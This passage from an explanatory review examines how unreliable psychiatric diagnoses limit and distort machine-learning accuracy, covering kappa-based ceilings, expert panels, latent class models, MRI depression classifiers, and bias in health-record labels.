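For major depression, with its field-trial kappa of 0.28, using kappa instead of its square root makes a large difference. With the square root, about 0.53, the formula gives a score of about 76% for a model that is always right. With 0.28, it gives 64%. If a real model scores 70%, the square-root version implies a true accuracy of about 88%, while the other version implies an impossible 121%.

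Taking the square root also works in the thousand-patient clinic. The kappa between the two clinicians is 0.48, and its square root, 0.69, is the kappa between the first clinician and the truth. The accuracy formula requires groups of equal size, so it would put a perfect model's score in that clinic at 85%, but the actual figure is 87%.

The estimate of 88% is therefore rough, and it is too high if clinicians make the same mistakes. Suppose a patient hides a manic episode from two clinicians, and both diagnose depression. Their agreement raises kappa although both are wrong, so the square root of kappa overstates how close either diagnosis is to the truth. A model that makes the clinician's mistakes also agrees with the clinician more often, so its true accuracy is lower than the formula gives.

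The ceiling can also flag suspicious scores. If a depression model scored 90% against labels with a kappa of 0.28, the labels might be more reliable than the kappa indicates, the model might have learned the clinicians' mistakes, or the developer might have let information from the test cases leak into the training. Schnack and Kahn found that models distinguishing people with schizophrenia from healthy people by brain scan levelled off at about 90% accuracy in small studies, which they thought probably reflected imperfect labels. But the field-trial kappa for schizophrenia, 0.46, implies a ceiling of about 84%. One likely reason for the gap is that the scan studies compared patients with healthy volunteers, which is easier than telling apart the patients in a psychiatric clinic.

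A low score can also have causes other than label errors. In studies with more than 150 people per group, the highest accuracies fell below 70%. Schnack and Kahn attribute this mainly to the patients, who differ more from one another in a large study than in a small, strictly selected one. So a developer cannot correct a score of 70% upwards on the assumption that label errors explain the whole shortfall.

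### Errors in training labels and errors in test labels

Wrong labels cause different problems in training and in testing. Suppose 80% of depressed people have some marker and 20% of other people do. A developer collects data from equal numbers of depressed and other people, but the labels come from clinicians who are right 76% of the time. Among people labelled "depressed", 65.6% have the marker, and among the rest 34.4% do. The difference has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 31.2, but a model trained on enough people will still learn that the marker indicates depression. It needs about five times as many people as it would with correct labels to estimate the difference with the same relative precision.

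A larger test set does not correct for unreliable diagnoses. A model that was always right might score 70% or 82% on 100 test patients, depending on luck, and almost exactly 76% on 100,000. The larger test gives a more precise estimate of how often the model agrees with the unreliable diagnoses, not of how often it is right. A developer with a limited budget may therefore do better to train on many cheap labels and pay for careful diagnoses in a smaller test group.

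Many studies have no separate test group and instead use cross-validation, in which the developer repeatedly holds out some participants, trains on the rest and tests on those held out. Schnack and Kahn point out that wrong labels then do harm twice, when the developer builds the model and when the developer scores it. Some common classifiers make this worse because they depend mainly on the people closest to the border between the two groups, who are probably also the hardest for clinicians to diagnose.

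All of this assumes random errors. Suppose instead that the clinician in the invented clinic misses the 60 ill patients because they complain of pain and never mention sadness, and wrongly diagnoses 70 of the well patients because they sleep badly. A model trained on a few of these diagnoses may not learn either pattern, but one trained on a million can learn both if its data include the complaints of pain and the poor sleep. Its accuracy measured against the clinician's diagnoses could then approach 100% while its true accuracy settled at 87%. The doctors in the Boberg survey who mistook schizophrenia for OCD made this kind of systematic error.

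### What noise costs in practice

In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) measured how random error affects prediction accuracy by adding it deliberately. They predicted people's age, grip strength and cognitive test scores from patterns of brain activity at rest. Then they added increasing amounts of random noise to these targets, made 100 noisy versions at each level, and trained and tested again. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in a target that the predictions explain, and reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how consistently a test ranks the same people when they retake it.

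For age, every drop of 0.2 in reliability cut R² by about a quarter. For grip strength and two cognitive scores, R² started at about 0.2 and halved as reliability fell from around 0.9 to 0.6. Under standard measurement error theory, noise in the test targets alone would have cut R² by only about a third. The rest of the loss probably came from training on noisy targets.

Noise also made the results vary widely. At a reliability of 0.46, the R² for grip strength ranged from −0.01, meaning no predictive power, to 0.12, depending only on which random numbers the researchers had added. Two teams studying the same question with equally noisy targets could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

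Gell and colleagues then compared the benefit of more reliable targets with that of more participants, using 5,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. For age, training on 652 people with a target reliability of 0.81 worked as well as training on the full sample with a target reliability of 0.49, with an R² of about 0.15 in both cases. For grip strength, which has a weaker link to brain activity, the more reliable training set had to be at least half the size of the less reliable one to match it. More participants always helped, but the gains were largest when the targets were reliable. Gell and colleagues caution that this does not justify small studies, because most links between brain and behaviour are weak and take large samples to estimate.

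The problem is probably worse in psychiatry than in these experiments. The participants were mostly healthy, and the targets were continuous measurements such as age. The added noise was purely random, so the experiments do not cover errors that a model can learn.

### Asking more clinicians

One remedy is to have several clinicians diagnose each patient and take a majority vote. In the invented clinic, a vote of three clinicians with independent errors would have a sensitivity of about 0.90 and a specificity of about 0.97. It would be right for about 95% of patients, compared with 87% for one clinician, so a perfect model scored against it would reach about 95%. The gain depends on how accurate each clinician is. If each were right 76% of the time, the accuracy implied by a kappa of 0.28, a vote of three would be right about 86% of the time.

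Mistakes that clinicians share limit the gain from adding votes, as they would have with the Boberg cases. If every clinician in the clinic is wrong about the same 65 of the 1,000 patients, more votes cannot raise accuracy above 93.5%.

More and better information about patients can correct mistakes that adding experts to a panel cannot. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) simulated panels of experts who judged patients from the results of four imperfect tests, then scored a new test against the panels' verdicts. Panels of two, three and ten experts gave the same average error, and so did studies of 100 and 1,000 patients. Making the four tests more accurate did reduce the error. In one scenario, with ten experts and 1,000 patients, a new test with a true sensitivity of 75% appeared to have a sensitivity of 59%. Most scenarios underestimated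 the new test. However, the simulated errors were independent, and a test that shared the panel's mistakes could look better than it is.

Psychiatrists developed the best-estimate diagnosis, which draws on more information. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Leckman and colleagues, who proposed it for lifetime diagnoses. Robert Spitzer then added follow-up over time and called the method LEAD, for longitudinal, expert, all data. He wanted a standard for checking a diagnostic interview. A later study used this approach to check the K-SADS-PL, an interview for children and adolescents. Five experienced child psychiatrists followed patients for at least three months and saw medical records, questionnaires, laboratory tests and reports from parents and teachers. They did not see the K-SADS-PL diagnoses.

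The psychiatrists had to work without seeing those diagnoses because a panel that sees the result of the test under study may lean towards it, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes this as incorporation bias. A panel used to evaluate a machine-learning model should likewise not see the model's output. Even then, the panel and the model may make the same errors if both rely on the same recorded interview.

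The best-estimate method can be quite reliable. In *Clinical and Methodological Factors Related to Reliability of the Best-Estimate Diagnostic Procedure* (1997), researchers studied 134 members of large families with many cases of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. A research assistant spent an average of 25 hours per person gathering and rating information. Two psychiatrists who did not know the relatives' diagnoses reviewed each file separately, and their diagnoses agreed with a kappa of 0.80. That is far above the field-trial figures, but both psychiatrists worked from the same recorded interview and records, which tends to raise agreement.

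The same study shows how knowing relatives' diagnoses can bias a panel. The field team that gathered the information inevitably knew these diagnoses. In 20 cases, the field team disagreed with a panel that did not know them, and in 19 of those the field team's choice was closer to the family's main diagnosis. In a genetic study that used the field team's labels, the disorder would appear to run in families partly because the diagnosticians expected it to.

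Readers often cannot tell how good a panel was. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, found that 83% of the studies they reviewed left out at least one critical piece of information about the panel. Kellerhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, reviewed 318 later studies and could not tell how the panel had reached its decisions in 21% of them. Only 5% of the studies recorded how unsure the experts remained about each patient. This uncertainty matters because *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019) shows by simulation that making an uncertain panel answer yes or no distorts the measured accuracy of the test being evaluated.

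The LEADING guideline is meant to improve this by listing 20 things to report, including how long the experts followed each patient, what information they saw, and how they combined their judgements. Eijsbroek and colleagues applied the list to 30 studies published in 2022 and 2023 and found that the studies left out a third of the items on average. Most did not report how much the experts agreed with one another or how valid the resulting diagnosis was. The guideline sets no minimum standard, such as a number of experts, so a study with a weak panel can comply fully, but a developer would be able to see the weakness.

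### Inferring the truth from patterns of agreement

A composite reference replaces the experts' discussion with a fixed rule that combines several imperfect tests. In the invented clinic, one rule might count a patient as ill if either of the two clinicians diagnoses the illness. That rule finds 96% of the ill patients but correctly clears only 81% of the others. A rule that requires both diagnoses finds 64% and clears 99%. Overall accuracy is 86% for the first rule and 89% for the second, against 87% for one clinician, so the choice mostly decides which kind of error ends up in the labels. Anyone can repeat a composite reference exactly, but using one means assuming that the rule suits the purpose and that the tests do not tend to err on the same patients.

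Latent class models use no fixed rule. They treat the true diagnosis as a hidden variable and estimate how common the illness is, and how accurate each clinician is, from the pattern of agreement. Two clinicians are not enough for these estimates. Faraone and Tsuang (1994), in *Measuring diagnostic accuracy in the absence of a "gold standard"*, reviewed methods of this kind for psychiatry and found that all of them start from this limitation. The three invented clinics below show why. They have different numbers of ill patients and clinicians of different accuracy, but two clinicians would produce practically the same results in each. Adding a third clinician's diagnoses makes it possible to distinguish them (figures are rounded).

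| Ill patients out of 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Two clinicians both diagnose | Neither diagnoses | Three clinicians all diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 199 | 579 | 175 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 199 | 579 | 154 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 199 | 579 | 139 |

Three clinicians can give eight patterns of answers, from all three diagnosing the illness to none diagnosing it. The eight counts must add up to 1,000, which leaves seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of people who are ill, and a sensitivity and specificity for each clinician. A computer can search for the values that best reproduce the observed counts.

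This works only if the clinicians' errors are independent among the ill and among the well. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why errors may not be independent: the tests work in similar ways, or all of them miss mild cases. A basic latent class model uses agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it counts shared errors as correct. For example, if three clinicians diagnosed depression in every patient who cried and no one else, the model would rate all three as perfectly accurate.

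Researchers can build some dependence into the model, but this requires more data or stronger assumptions. *MetaBayesDTA* (2023) includes an example with a dementia questionnaire. Allowing the questionnaire's errors to correlate with those of the reference tests lowered its estimated sensitivity to 0.89 and specificity to 0.71, and the model fitted the data better. Dependence was also a problem in the 1997 family study, whose researchers had to leave the panel's diagnoses out of their latent class analysis because two panel members had already diagnosed the same patients separately. They concluded that the best-estimate method's main weakness was missed cases, since its specificity was at least 0.89 for every diagnosis. But the remaining diagnoses all drew on the same interviews and records, so their errors were probably not independent either.

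According to *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the tests in a latent class model must also all correspond to the same underlying disease. This assumption is harder to check in psychiatry, where a questionnaire score, a billing code and a clinician's diagnosis may each pick out a different condition. The model will still produce a hidden variable from them, but that variable may not match what anyone means by depression.

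Researchers who have only one test must get the missing information from elsewhere. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (2025) uses a latent class model to estimate how many Americans have major depression from PHQ-9 answers in a national survey. It takes the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity from an earlier meta-analysis that compared it with diagnostic interviews. The estimate therefore approximates how many people an interviewer would diagnose, including the interviewer's mistakes.

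## Brain scans labelled by diagnosis: detecting depression from MRI

Most attempts to detect depression from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) take their labels from a diagnostic interview. Many small studies reported accuracies of 80% or more. As studies grew larger, accuracy fell to about 60%, and in some tests to little better than the 50% that guessing would give.

### From interview to accuracy figure

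Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) used data from a typical project of this kind in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*. In two German studies, trained raters used a structured interview, the SCID, to diagnose volunteers. The researchers excluded anyone with a neurological illness, a serious medical condition, a substance-related disorder or a head injury. Healthy controls also had to have no psychiatric disorder, past or present. These rules make detecting depression easier than it would be in a clinic.

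Software fitted each brain scan to a standard shape and estimated the amount of grey matter at 58,255 points. Flint and colleagues then trained a linear support vector machine, a common classifier that gives each point a weight, adds up the weighted values and sets the boundary between patients and controls with the widest possible margin on either side. Its accuracy was 61% with 934 patients and 934 controls.

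More sophisticated methods did not help much. In a 2018 competition on the same collection of scans, 49 teams attempted this task, and accuracy on a separate test set ranged from 60% to 65%.

### Why accuracy fell as studies grew

Flint and colleagues investigated why small studies seemed so accurate, when more data should make a model better. They repeatedly drew small samples from their own data and treated each one as a complete study. Accuracy ranged from 10% to 95% with 20 people per sample, and from 35% to 81% with 100.

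Small test groups were the main reason measured accuracy varied so widely. Flint and colleagues trained one model on 1,254 people and tested it on many random groups of 20. The same model's accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% across these groups, and it was 70% or higher in 30% of them. Training on few people distorted the results much less, as long as the test group was large. A classifier that only guessed showed a similar spread, so the effect has nothing to do with depression or the brain.

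Chance lowers measured accuracy as often as it raises it, so chance alone cannot explain why small studies reported higher accuracy on average. Selective publication raises the published average, because a team that gets 85% is more likely to publish than a team that gets 45%.

Large studies have a different problem, because they usually combine scans from many hospitals, and scanners leave traces in the images that a program could learn to recognise. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,365 people from 30 cohorts in ENIGMA, an international consortium that pools brain scans. Patients made up 25% of the largest cohort and 61% of another large one. A program that recognised the cohort could guess "healthy" for everyone in the first and "depressed" for everyone in the second. For those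 two cohorts, this would give a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 67%, without any information about depression.

Belov and colleagues found signs that their models relied on differences between sites. Balanced accuracy was about 62% when every site contributed people to both training and testing, but about 51% on sites left out of training. After they applied ComBat, a statistical method that evens out differences between sites in the average and spread of each measurement, accuracy was about 52% however they divided the data. Using equal numbers of patients and controls within each site also lowered accuracy, from 61% to 53%. The researchers acknowledge that ComBat may remove faint real differences along with the artificial ones. But accuracy on new sites was near chance without ComBat too, so overcorrection cannot be the main reason for the poor result.

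Those models used the thickness, area and volume of brain regions. Gallo, El-Gazzar and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder*, instead used functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together while a person lies at rest in the scanner. Their data came from two consortia, with 3,377 people in 48 cohorts, and the average accuracy was 61%. Models trained on one consortium and tested on the other were 53% to 56% accurate. Some multi-site studies have reported higher accuracy, including one by Qin, cited by Belov and colleagues, which reported 81.5% from resting brain activity.

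*A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (Winter, Blanke and colleagues, 2023; published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2024) avoided many of these problems. Its 1,801 participants came from one carefully assessed group, and their scans were harmonised. Winter and colleagues trained 2.4 million models on brain structure, brain activity, the white-matter connections between regions and a genetic risk score. Accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%, and combining all the types of scan did not improve it.

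### The high figures of 2026

Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, quotes a much higher pooled accuracy for depression, 82.5%, from a meta-analysis of 176 studies with 60,926 participants. The studies used many kinds of biological and neuropsychological markers, so the figure is not specific to MRI.

Morgado warns that most studies of diagnostic models relied on internal validation, in which the test cases come from the same data set as the training cases. Few used external validation, which tests a model on data from a study, site or population that played no part in building it. A review of brain-imaging models that Morgado cites rated 83.1% of the models at high risk of bias. Pooling averages out chance errors in small studies but keeps any error that most of them share. The narrow confidence interval around the 82.5% (81.0% to 83.9%) therefore reflects the amount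 of data and does not show that the models would work in a new hospital.

In *Machine learning-based morphological brain analysis in schizophrenia and unaffected siblings*, Ishida, Tanigaki and colleagues (2026) reported 97.9% accuracy in separating people with schizophrenia from healthy controls. They used five public databases of brain scans to train five models, leaving out a different database each time, and averaged the five models' scores for every participant.

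That averaging explains much of the result. For any one participant, four of the five models had trained on scans from the participant's own database, usually including the participant's own scan. A fairer test is how each model did on the database it had not trained on:

| Database | AUC of the averaged score | AUC when the database was left out |
|---|---|---|
| MCICShare | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| COBRE | 0.9996 | 0.919 |
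| BrainGluSchi | 0.995 | 0.916 |
| NMorphCH | 0.998 | 0.822 |
| NUSDAST | 0.998 | 0.792 |

The figures in the right-hand column are strangely uneven but still good, and they are better than those most of the large studies described above found for depression. They also fit the wider literature on schizophrenia. *Magnetic resonance imaging–based machine learning classification of schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Di Camillo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 119 studies and found a sensitivity of 79.9% with internal validation and 69.2% with external validation. Specificity was 80.5% and 74.2% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

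Schizophrenia probably leaves a stronger trace on MRI than depression does. But part of that trace may come from treatment, since many patients have taken antipsychotic drugs for years by the time researchers scan them.

### Age, diagnosis and the UK Biobank

Easley, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Opaque ontology*, ran the same test on 17 diagnostic groups, some of them mental disorders and some diseases of the nervous system. They used brain scans from UK Biobank and took their labels from ICD-10 codes in participants' linked medical records. They matched each patient to a control of the same sex and similar age who moved a similar amount in the scanner. Controls had no codes for mental disorders or diseases of the nervous system.

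Easley and colleagues mainly used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They trained these models on 20 sets of measurements: two of brain structure, 17 of resting brain activity and one of social background and lifestyle. To check the method, they also tested whether the models could distinguish the oldest participants from the youngest, using groups the same size as the largest and smallest diagnostic groups.

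| Task | Measurements | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 67–70 against 40–42 | Brain structure | About 2,700 | 94% |
| Age 67–70 against 40–42 | Brain structure | About 250 | 90% |
| Demyelinating diseases, such as multiple sclerosis | Brain structure | About 250 | 68% |
| Depression | Social background and lifestyle | About 2,700 | 58% |

Models based on brain structure reliably beat chance for only one of the 17 diagnostic groups, the demyelinating diseases. For depression, three sets of brain-activity measurements beat chance, but the best result came from data that contained no information about the brain. Easley and colleagues set a strict threshold for statistical significance. With a looser one, more groups would have counted as beating chance, but the accuracies would still have been close to 50% for most groups.

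They also trained a single model to sort 1,062 people into the 17 diagnoses or the control group. It misclassified 92% of them, while random guessing would have misclassified about 94%.

The age test shows that the models can find usable information in the scans. But Easley and colleagues made the task easier by comparing people at opposite ends of the age range, about 25 years apart, and leaving out everyone in between. The equivalent for depression would be to compare severely ill patients with exceptionally healthy people. The researchers suggest that this might give higher accuracy, but they could not do it with the information on severity in UK Biobank.

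### Four explanations for the low accuracy

Site effects are the easiest possible explanation to test, because researchers can hold out whole sites. They raised accuracy in the ENIGMA data, which helps explain why some earlier figures were too high, but they do not explain the low UK Biobank figures, since Easley and colleagues got similar results when holding out one site at a time.

Unreliable labels account for part of the shortfall. Easley and colleagues think the ICD-10 groups may be unreliable targets, noting that software had translated hospital and general practice records into the codes, with known errors. A code also shows only that someone once received a diagnosis, and that person may not have been depressed on the day of the scan.

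But label errors would have to be very common to produce results this low. If the age labels had been wrong as often as the field-trial kappa for depression implies, a model that was really 94% accurate would still have scored about 73%, by the formula in the previous section. Interview diagnoses are more careful than diagnostic codes, but models using them have not done much better, with accuracies of 61% for Flint and colleagues and at most 62% for Winter and colleagues. When Winter and colleagues simulated perfect reliability, accuracy did not improve substantially. These calculations deal with random errors and could miss a consistent bias among interviewers.

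That leaves a weak brain signal, or several conditions under one name. Accuracy alone cannot tell these apart, as two invented cases show. Imagine 100 patients and 100 controls:

- In the first case, 20 of the patients have a distinct illness with an unmistakable marker, and nobody else has the marker. A model that detects it finds those 20 and clears all 100 controls, so it is right about 120 of 200 people, or 60%.
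- In the second case, all the patients have the same illness, which shifts some brain measurement by half a standard deviation on average. The best dividing line is also right about 60% of the time.

In the first case, sensitivity is 20% and specificity is 100%, while in the second both are about 60%. Gallo and colleagues report that sensitivity and specificity were balanced, which is evidence against a single clearly marked subtype among the patients. It doesn't rule out several subtypes with fainter markers, or markers that their measurements missed.

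Several teams have tested whether accuracy improves in more uniform groups of patients. Belov and colleagues split theirs by sex, age at first episode, number of episodes and use of antidepressants, and accuracy stayed near chance after they accounted for site effects. Winter and colleagues got no better results after dividing people by age, sex or whether they had recovered. Gallo and colleagues analysed patients with and without medication separately and got an average accuracy of 62%. These results make it unlikely that the diagnosis combines different conditions that can be separated using characteristics clinicians already record. A biological subtype could include patients from all of these groups, and researchers have looked for such subtypes by grouping patients without using diagnoses.

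The signal could also be weak because the measurements are poor. Thickness and volume are coarse summaries of a brain, and they did only moderately well even on demyelinating diseases, which damage tissue in ways that doctors routinely look for on MRI. Developers keep trying richer inputs. For example, in *MUSA*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) designed a new way to combine structural and functional scans because they thought existing methods did it too crudely.

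The data resolve the question of site effects fairly well and limit how much random label error can explain, but they do not distinguish a faint signal in most patients from stronger signals in small, unidentified groups. The age comparison cannot distinguish them either because, unlike a depression diagnosis, age is known almost exactly, means the same thing in everyone, and changes the brain a great deal.

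### Would high accuracy validate the diagnosis?

The philosopher van Oosterzee (2024) argues in *AI and mental health* that even if a later model reached 95%, this would not prove that depression, as the DSM defines it, is a real condition with a signature in the brain.

Van Oosterzee calls supervised models "expert mimicry" systems because they are trained to give the clinician's answer. That answer is a DSM category, which describes symptoms but predicts little about the patient's future or which treatment will work. The argument is that a patient gains nothing even from a model that reproduces the category perfectly, because its label is no more informative than the clinician's.

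Van Oosterzee argues that if the model did discover the underlying mechanism, nobody could tell. Suppose that some mechanism is present in 60 of 100 people with a depression diagnosis and in 10 of 100 controls. A model that detected it perfectly would agree with the labels for 60 patients and 90 controls, and would score 75%. A model that copied the clinicians' habits could score higher without detecting the mechanism. To recognise the better model, researchers would need labels based on the mechanism itself, and those do not exist because nobody has found it. High accuracy would therefore show only that the model had reproduced the mixture of conditions in the diagnosis, and might entrench categories that ought to change.

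Random errors in the training data largely cancel out when a model trains on enough patients, so Van Oosterzee's claim that a supervised model cannot be more valid than its training data holds only for consistent errors.

High accuracy would also be some evidence that depression is a valid diagnostic category. Robins and Guze counted laboratory findings among their five phases of validation, and a brain pattern that reliably identified depressed people at hospitals outside the training data would be such a finding. But it would also have to distinguish them from people with other disorders, and most studies compare patients only with healthy volunteers.

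In the schizophrenia study, Ishida and colleagues' score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a brain looks more like those of patients with schizophrenia. Healthy controls averaged 0.11. Nine people with bipolar disorder averaged 0.57, and 12 with schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of both conditions, averaged 0.63. The groups are tiny, but the model seems to have learned something that these disorders share. Its accuracy in telling patients with schizophrenia from healthy people provides very little evidence about whether the DSM draws the line between these disorders in the right place, so van Oosterzee's conclusion still holds on this point.

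A defender of these models could reply that their mistakes are useful. If a model keeps classifying certain patients as healthy controls, perhaps those patients have a different condition, and psychiatrists could study them and revise the category. A model could then improve on the diagnoses it was trained on.

A model's errors can reveal subgroups of depression only if they reflect real differences between patients. At 62% accuracy, a model misclassifies 38 of every 100 people, and most of those errors may occur because the scans contain too little information. Gallo and colleagues compared the people their model classified correctly with those it misclassified and found no significant difference in brain connectivity. Winter and colleagues' analysis of errors was slightly more encouraging, since it suggested symptom severity as one possible basis for subgroups. Di Camillo and colleagues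 likewise found that models detected schizophrenia better in studies whose patients had more severe hallucinations and delusions. Such differences might lead psychiatrists to grade an illness by severity, but they would not show that it was two illnesses.

When even a good model disagrees with the clinician about a patient, this counts as the model's mistake, but either of them could be wrong. The scan can't be used to tell which, because the model has already used it. That takes other evidence, such as how the illness develops, whether it runs in the family or which treatment helps.

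Researchers could try this on a group in Ishida and colleagues' study, 34 siblings of people with schizophrenia who were not ill themselves. Seven of them scored above 0.5, the model's threshold for classifying someone as a patient. Ishida and colleagues estimate that siblings were 3.8 times more likely than healthy controls to look like patients. That ratio is probably too high, because the models had trained on most of the controls, which lowers the controls' scores, but on none of the siblings.

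Following the siblings for ten years would be more informative. If the seven developed psychosis more often than the other 27, the model would have detected a risk that the diagnosis missed. If they did not, its answers about them were probably errors. Van Oosterzee recommends a similar approach, training models on outcomes such as prognosis and response to treatment instead of on DSM categories.

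## Health records: the same patients under three definitions of depression

Many people with depression have a health record, but most will never give a research interview or have a brain scan for a study. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026) cites a review of 19 studies that applied machine learning to health records to detect or predict depression. Most of the studies took their labels from billing codes, antidepressant prescriptions or both, and only one used a questionnaire that patients filled in.

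To test how much the definition of depression matters, Tonge and Adams trained the same kind of model on the same patients three times, using a different definition each time.

### How a diagnosis gets into a record

Before a record contains a depression code, the person has to go to a clinic, and their low mood has to come up in a visit that may be mainly about diabetes or blood pressure. The clinician then has to recognise the symptoms as depression and enter the code, usually so that the clinic can bill for the visit. A qualified clinician can assign the code on judgement alone, without a test or questionnaire score.

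Depressed people can be missed at every step, so missed cases are probably more common than false ones. Tonge and Adams cite a study of more than 2,000 primary care patients, in which doctors diagnosed depression in only 37.7% of those who scored high on the PHQ-9. Patients and doctors agreed on individual symptoms hardly more often than chance would predict, with kappas from 0.001 to 0.101.

Some groups are missed more often than others. According to research reviewed by Tonge and Adams, Black patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have a mental health problem diagnosed or addressed during an office visit, and differences in prevalence do not explain the gap. In one experiment, doctors assessed simulated patients with probable depression who were identical except for race. The doctors gave more weight to physical symptoms and were less certain of the diagnosis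 when the patient was Black than when the patient was White.

Diagnosis codes and antidepressant prescriptions usually agree, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because a doctor who misses a patient's depression enters no code and prescribes no antidepressant.

### Three labels for 644,387 patients

The records came from OCHIN, a non-profit that runs a shared record system for community health centres and similar clinics across the United States. Tonge and Adams used each adult patient's first visit with a valid PHQ-9 score between 2012 and 2019.

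Of the 644,387 patients, 43% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, but only 19% had a depression code. Because people can score 10 without being depressed, Tonge and Adams counted patients as depressed by questionnaire only if they scored 26 or 27 out of 27. To score 26, a patient has to report nearly every symptom nearly every day, including thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days.

Even among the 8,066 patients who scored near the maximum on the depression questionnaire, only 44.5% had a depression code. Some of the others may have had a code for bipolar disorder instead or been diagnosed at a later visit, but a model trained on codes would still count up to 4,500 of these patients as not depressed.

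The opposite disagreement was rarer, with clinicians coding depression in 4.4% of the patients with low scores. Some of these codes may be correct too, since treatment may have worked by the time the patient filled in the questionnaire.

Tonge and Adams used classification trees, which divide patients into two groups by a single feature, such as whether they have an anxiety diagnosis, then divide each group again by another feature, and so on. At each point the algorithm picks the division that best separates patients labelled "depressed" from the rest. A new patient's score is the share of patients labelled "depressed" in the group where that patient ends up. The features were demographic details, vital signs, other diagnoses and some information on social circumstances. Tonge and Adams trained each tree on 70% of the patients and tested it on the other 30%.

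They then ranked the features with a method called SHAP, which estimates how far each feature moved each patient's prediction up or down.

| Label | Patients with the label | AUC on test patients (95% interval) | Flagged patients who had the label | Five most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's code | 18.9% | 0.63 (0.63 to 0.64) | 37% | Anxiety diagnosis, race recorded as White, unmarried, smoking, female |
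| PHQ-9 score of 26 or 27 | 1.3% | 0.62 (0.57 to 0.66) | 3% | Younger age, anxiety diagnosis, unmarried, systolic and diastolic blood pressure |
| Both | About 0.6% | 0.63 (0.54 to 0.73) | 1% | Younger age, anxiety diagnosis, unmarried, no hypertension, heterosexual |

None of the trees predicted its label well. The patients each tree flagged were only about twice as likely as the average patient to have that label.

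### Similar accuracy, different predictors

The AUCs alone would give a developer no reason to prefer one label to another, but being White and being female were among the top five features only when the label was the clinician's code.

Clinicians' habits can produce this. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 White patients and 200 of 1,000 Black patients are depressed, and that clinicians enter a code for 120 of the depressed White patients and 70 of the depressed Black patients. Race is unrelated to depression here, so a model that used only race would have an AUC of 0.50 against the truth. Against the codes, its AUC would be 0.57, so the bias in the labels would look like predictive power. A clinic that used the model to decide whom to screen would start with its White patients, and the screening would add more codes to their records.

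The results for anxiety may have a similar explanation. An anxiety diagnosis mostly raised the prediction when the label was the clinician's code but lowered it for several patients when the label was the PHQ-9 score. The anxiety diagnosis also comes from a clinician, and a clinician who records one psychiatric disorder is probably more likely to record another.

The study cannot show that bias caused the difference, though, because the labels differ in severity as well as in source. The code covers everything from mild to severe depression, while the questionnaire label covers only the most extreme scores. Younger age may rank high for the questionnaire label because the most severely depressed patients in these clinics are young, rather than because patients describe their depression differently from their doctors. When Tonge and Adams retrained the trees with a lower cut-off of 20, the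 questionnaire tree detected 49% of its cases instead of 28%, but they published feature rankings only for the higher cut-off.

Single trees are also unstable, since changing a few patients can change the first division and everything below it. Tonge and Adams chose them because a reader can follow how a single tree reaches its answer, but a random forest might have produced steadier rankings. They describe the clinician-coded model as the best performer, but the intervals around the AUCs overlap, so its slight lead could be chance.

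The main limitation is that nobody interviewed the patients. White patients in these clinics may actually have been depressed more often, in which case a model should use race. The PHQ-9 also makes errors when compared with interviews, so a label based on patients' own answers can't be assumed correct. Structured interviews with a few hundred patients could resolve much of this uncertainty if researchers included some with both a diagnosis code and a high PHQ-9 score, some with only one, and some with neither.

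### Schizophrenia diagnoses and race

Clinicians seem to overlook depression in Black Americans, but they diagnose schizophrenia in Black Americans more often than in White Americans. *The weaponization of medicine* cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Olbert and colleagues, which found that Black people were about 2.4 times as likely as White people to have the diagnosis. *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits* found that Black patients made 24% of visits to doctors' offices for schizophrenia between 2010 and 2015, although Black people make up about 13% of the population. By contrast, in a study reported by Psychiatric News (2023), Asian patients were 0.78 times as likely and Hispanic patients 0.85 times as likely as White patients to have a diagnosis of non-affective psychosis.

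Some of the excess may be misdiagnosis. *The weaponization of medicine* gives the example of a patient whom the police have stopped seven times in a month and who says that people are "out to get me". A White psychologist may take this for a paranoid delusion, while a Black psychologist may find it reasonable. Some of the excess may also be real, because poverty and discrimination could raise the risk of psychosis. The researchers quoted by Psychiatric News call the causes "likely multifactorial".

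If the gap arose because clinicians asked Black and White patients different questions, structured interviews should narrow it. In Olbert's meta-analysis, they did not narrow it significantly. This is consistent with a real difference in illness, but also with biased interpretation, because interviewers who ask every patient the same questions must still judge whether a suspicion is a delusion.

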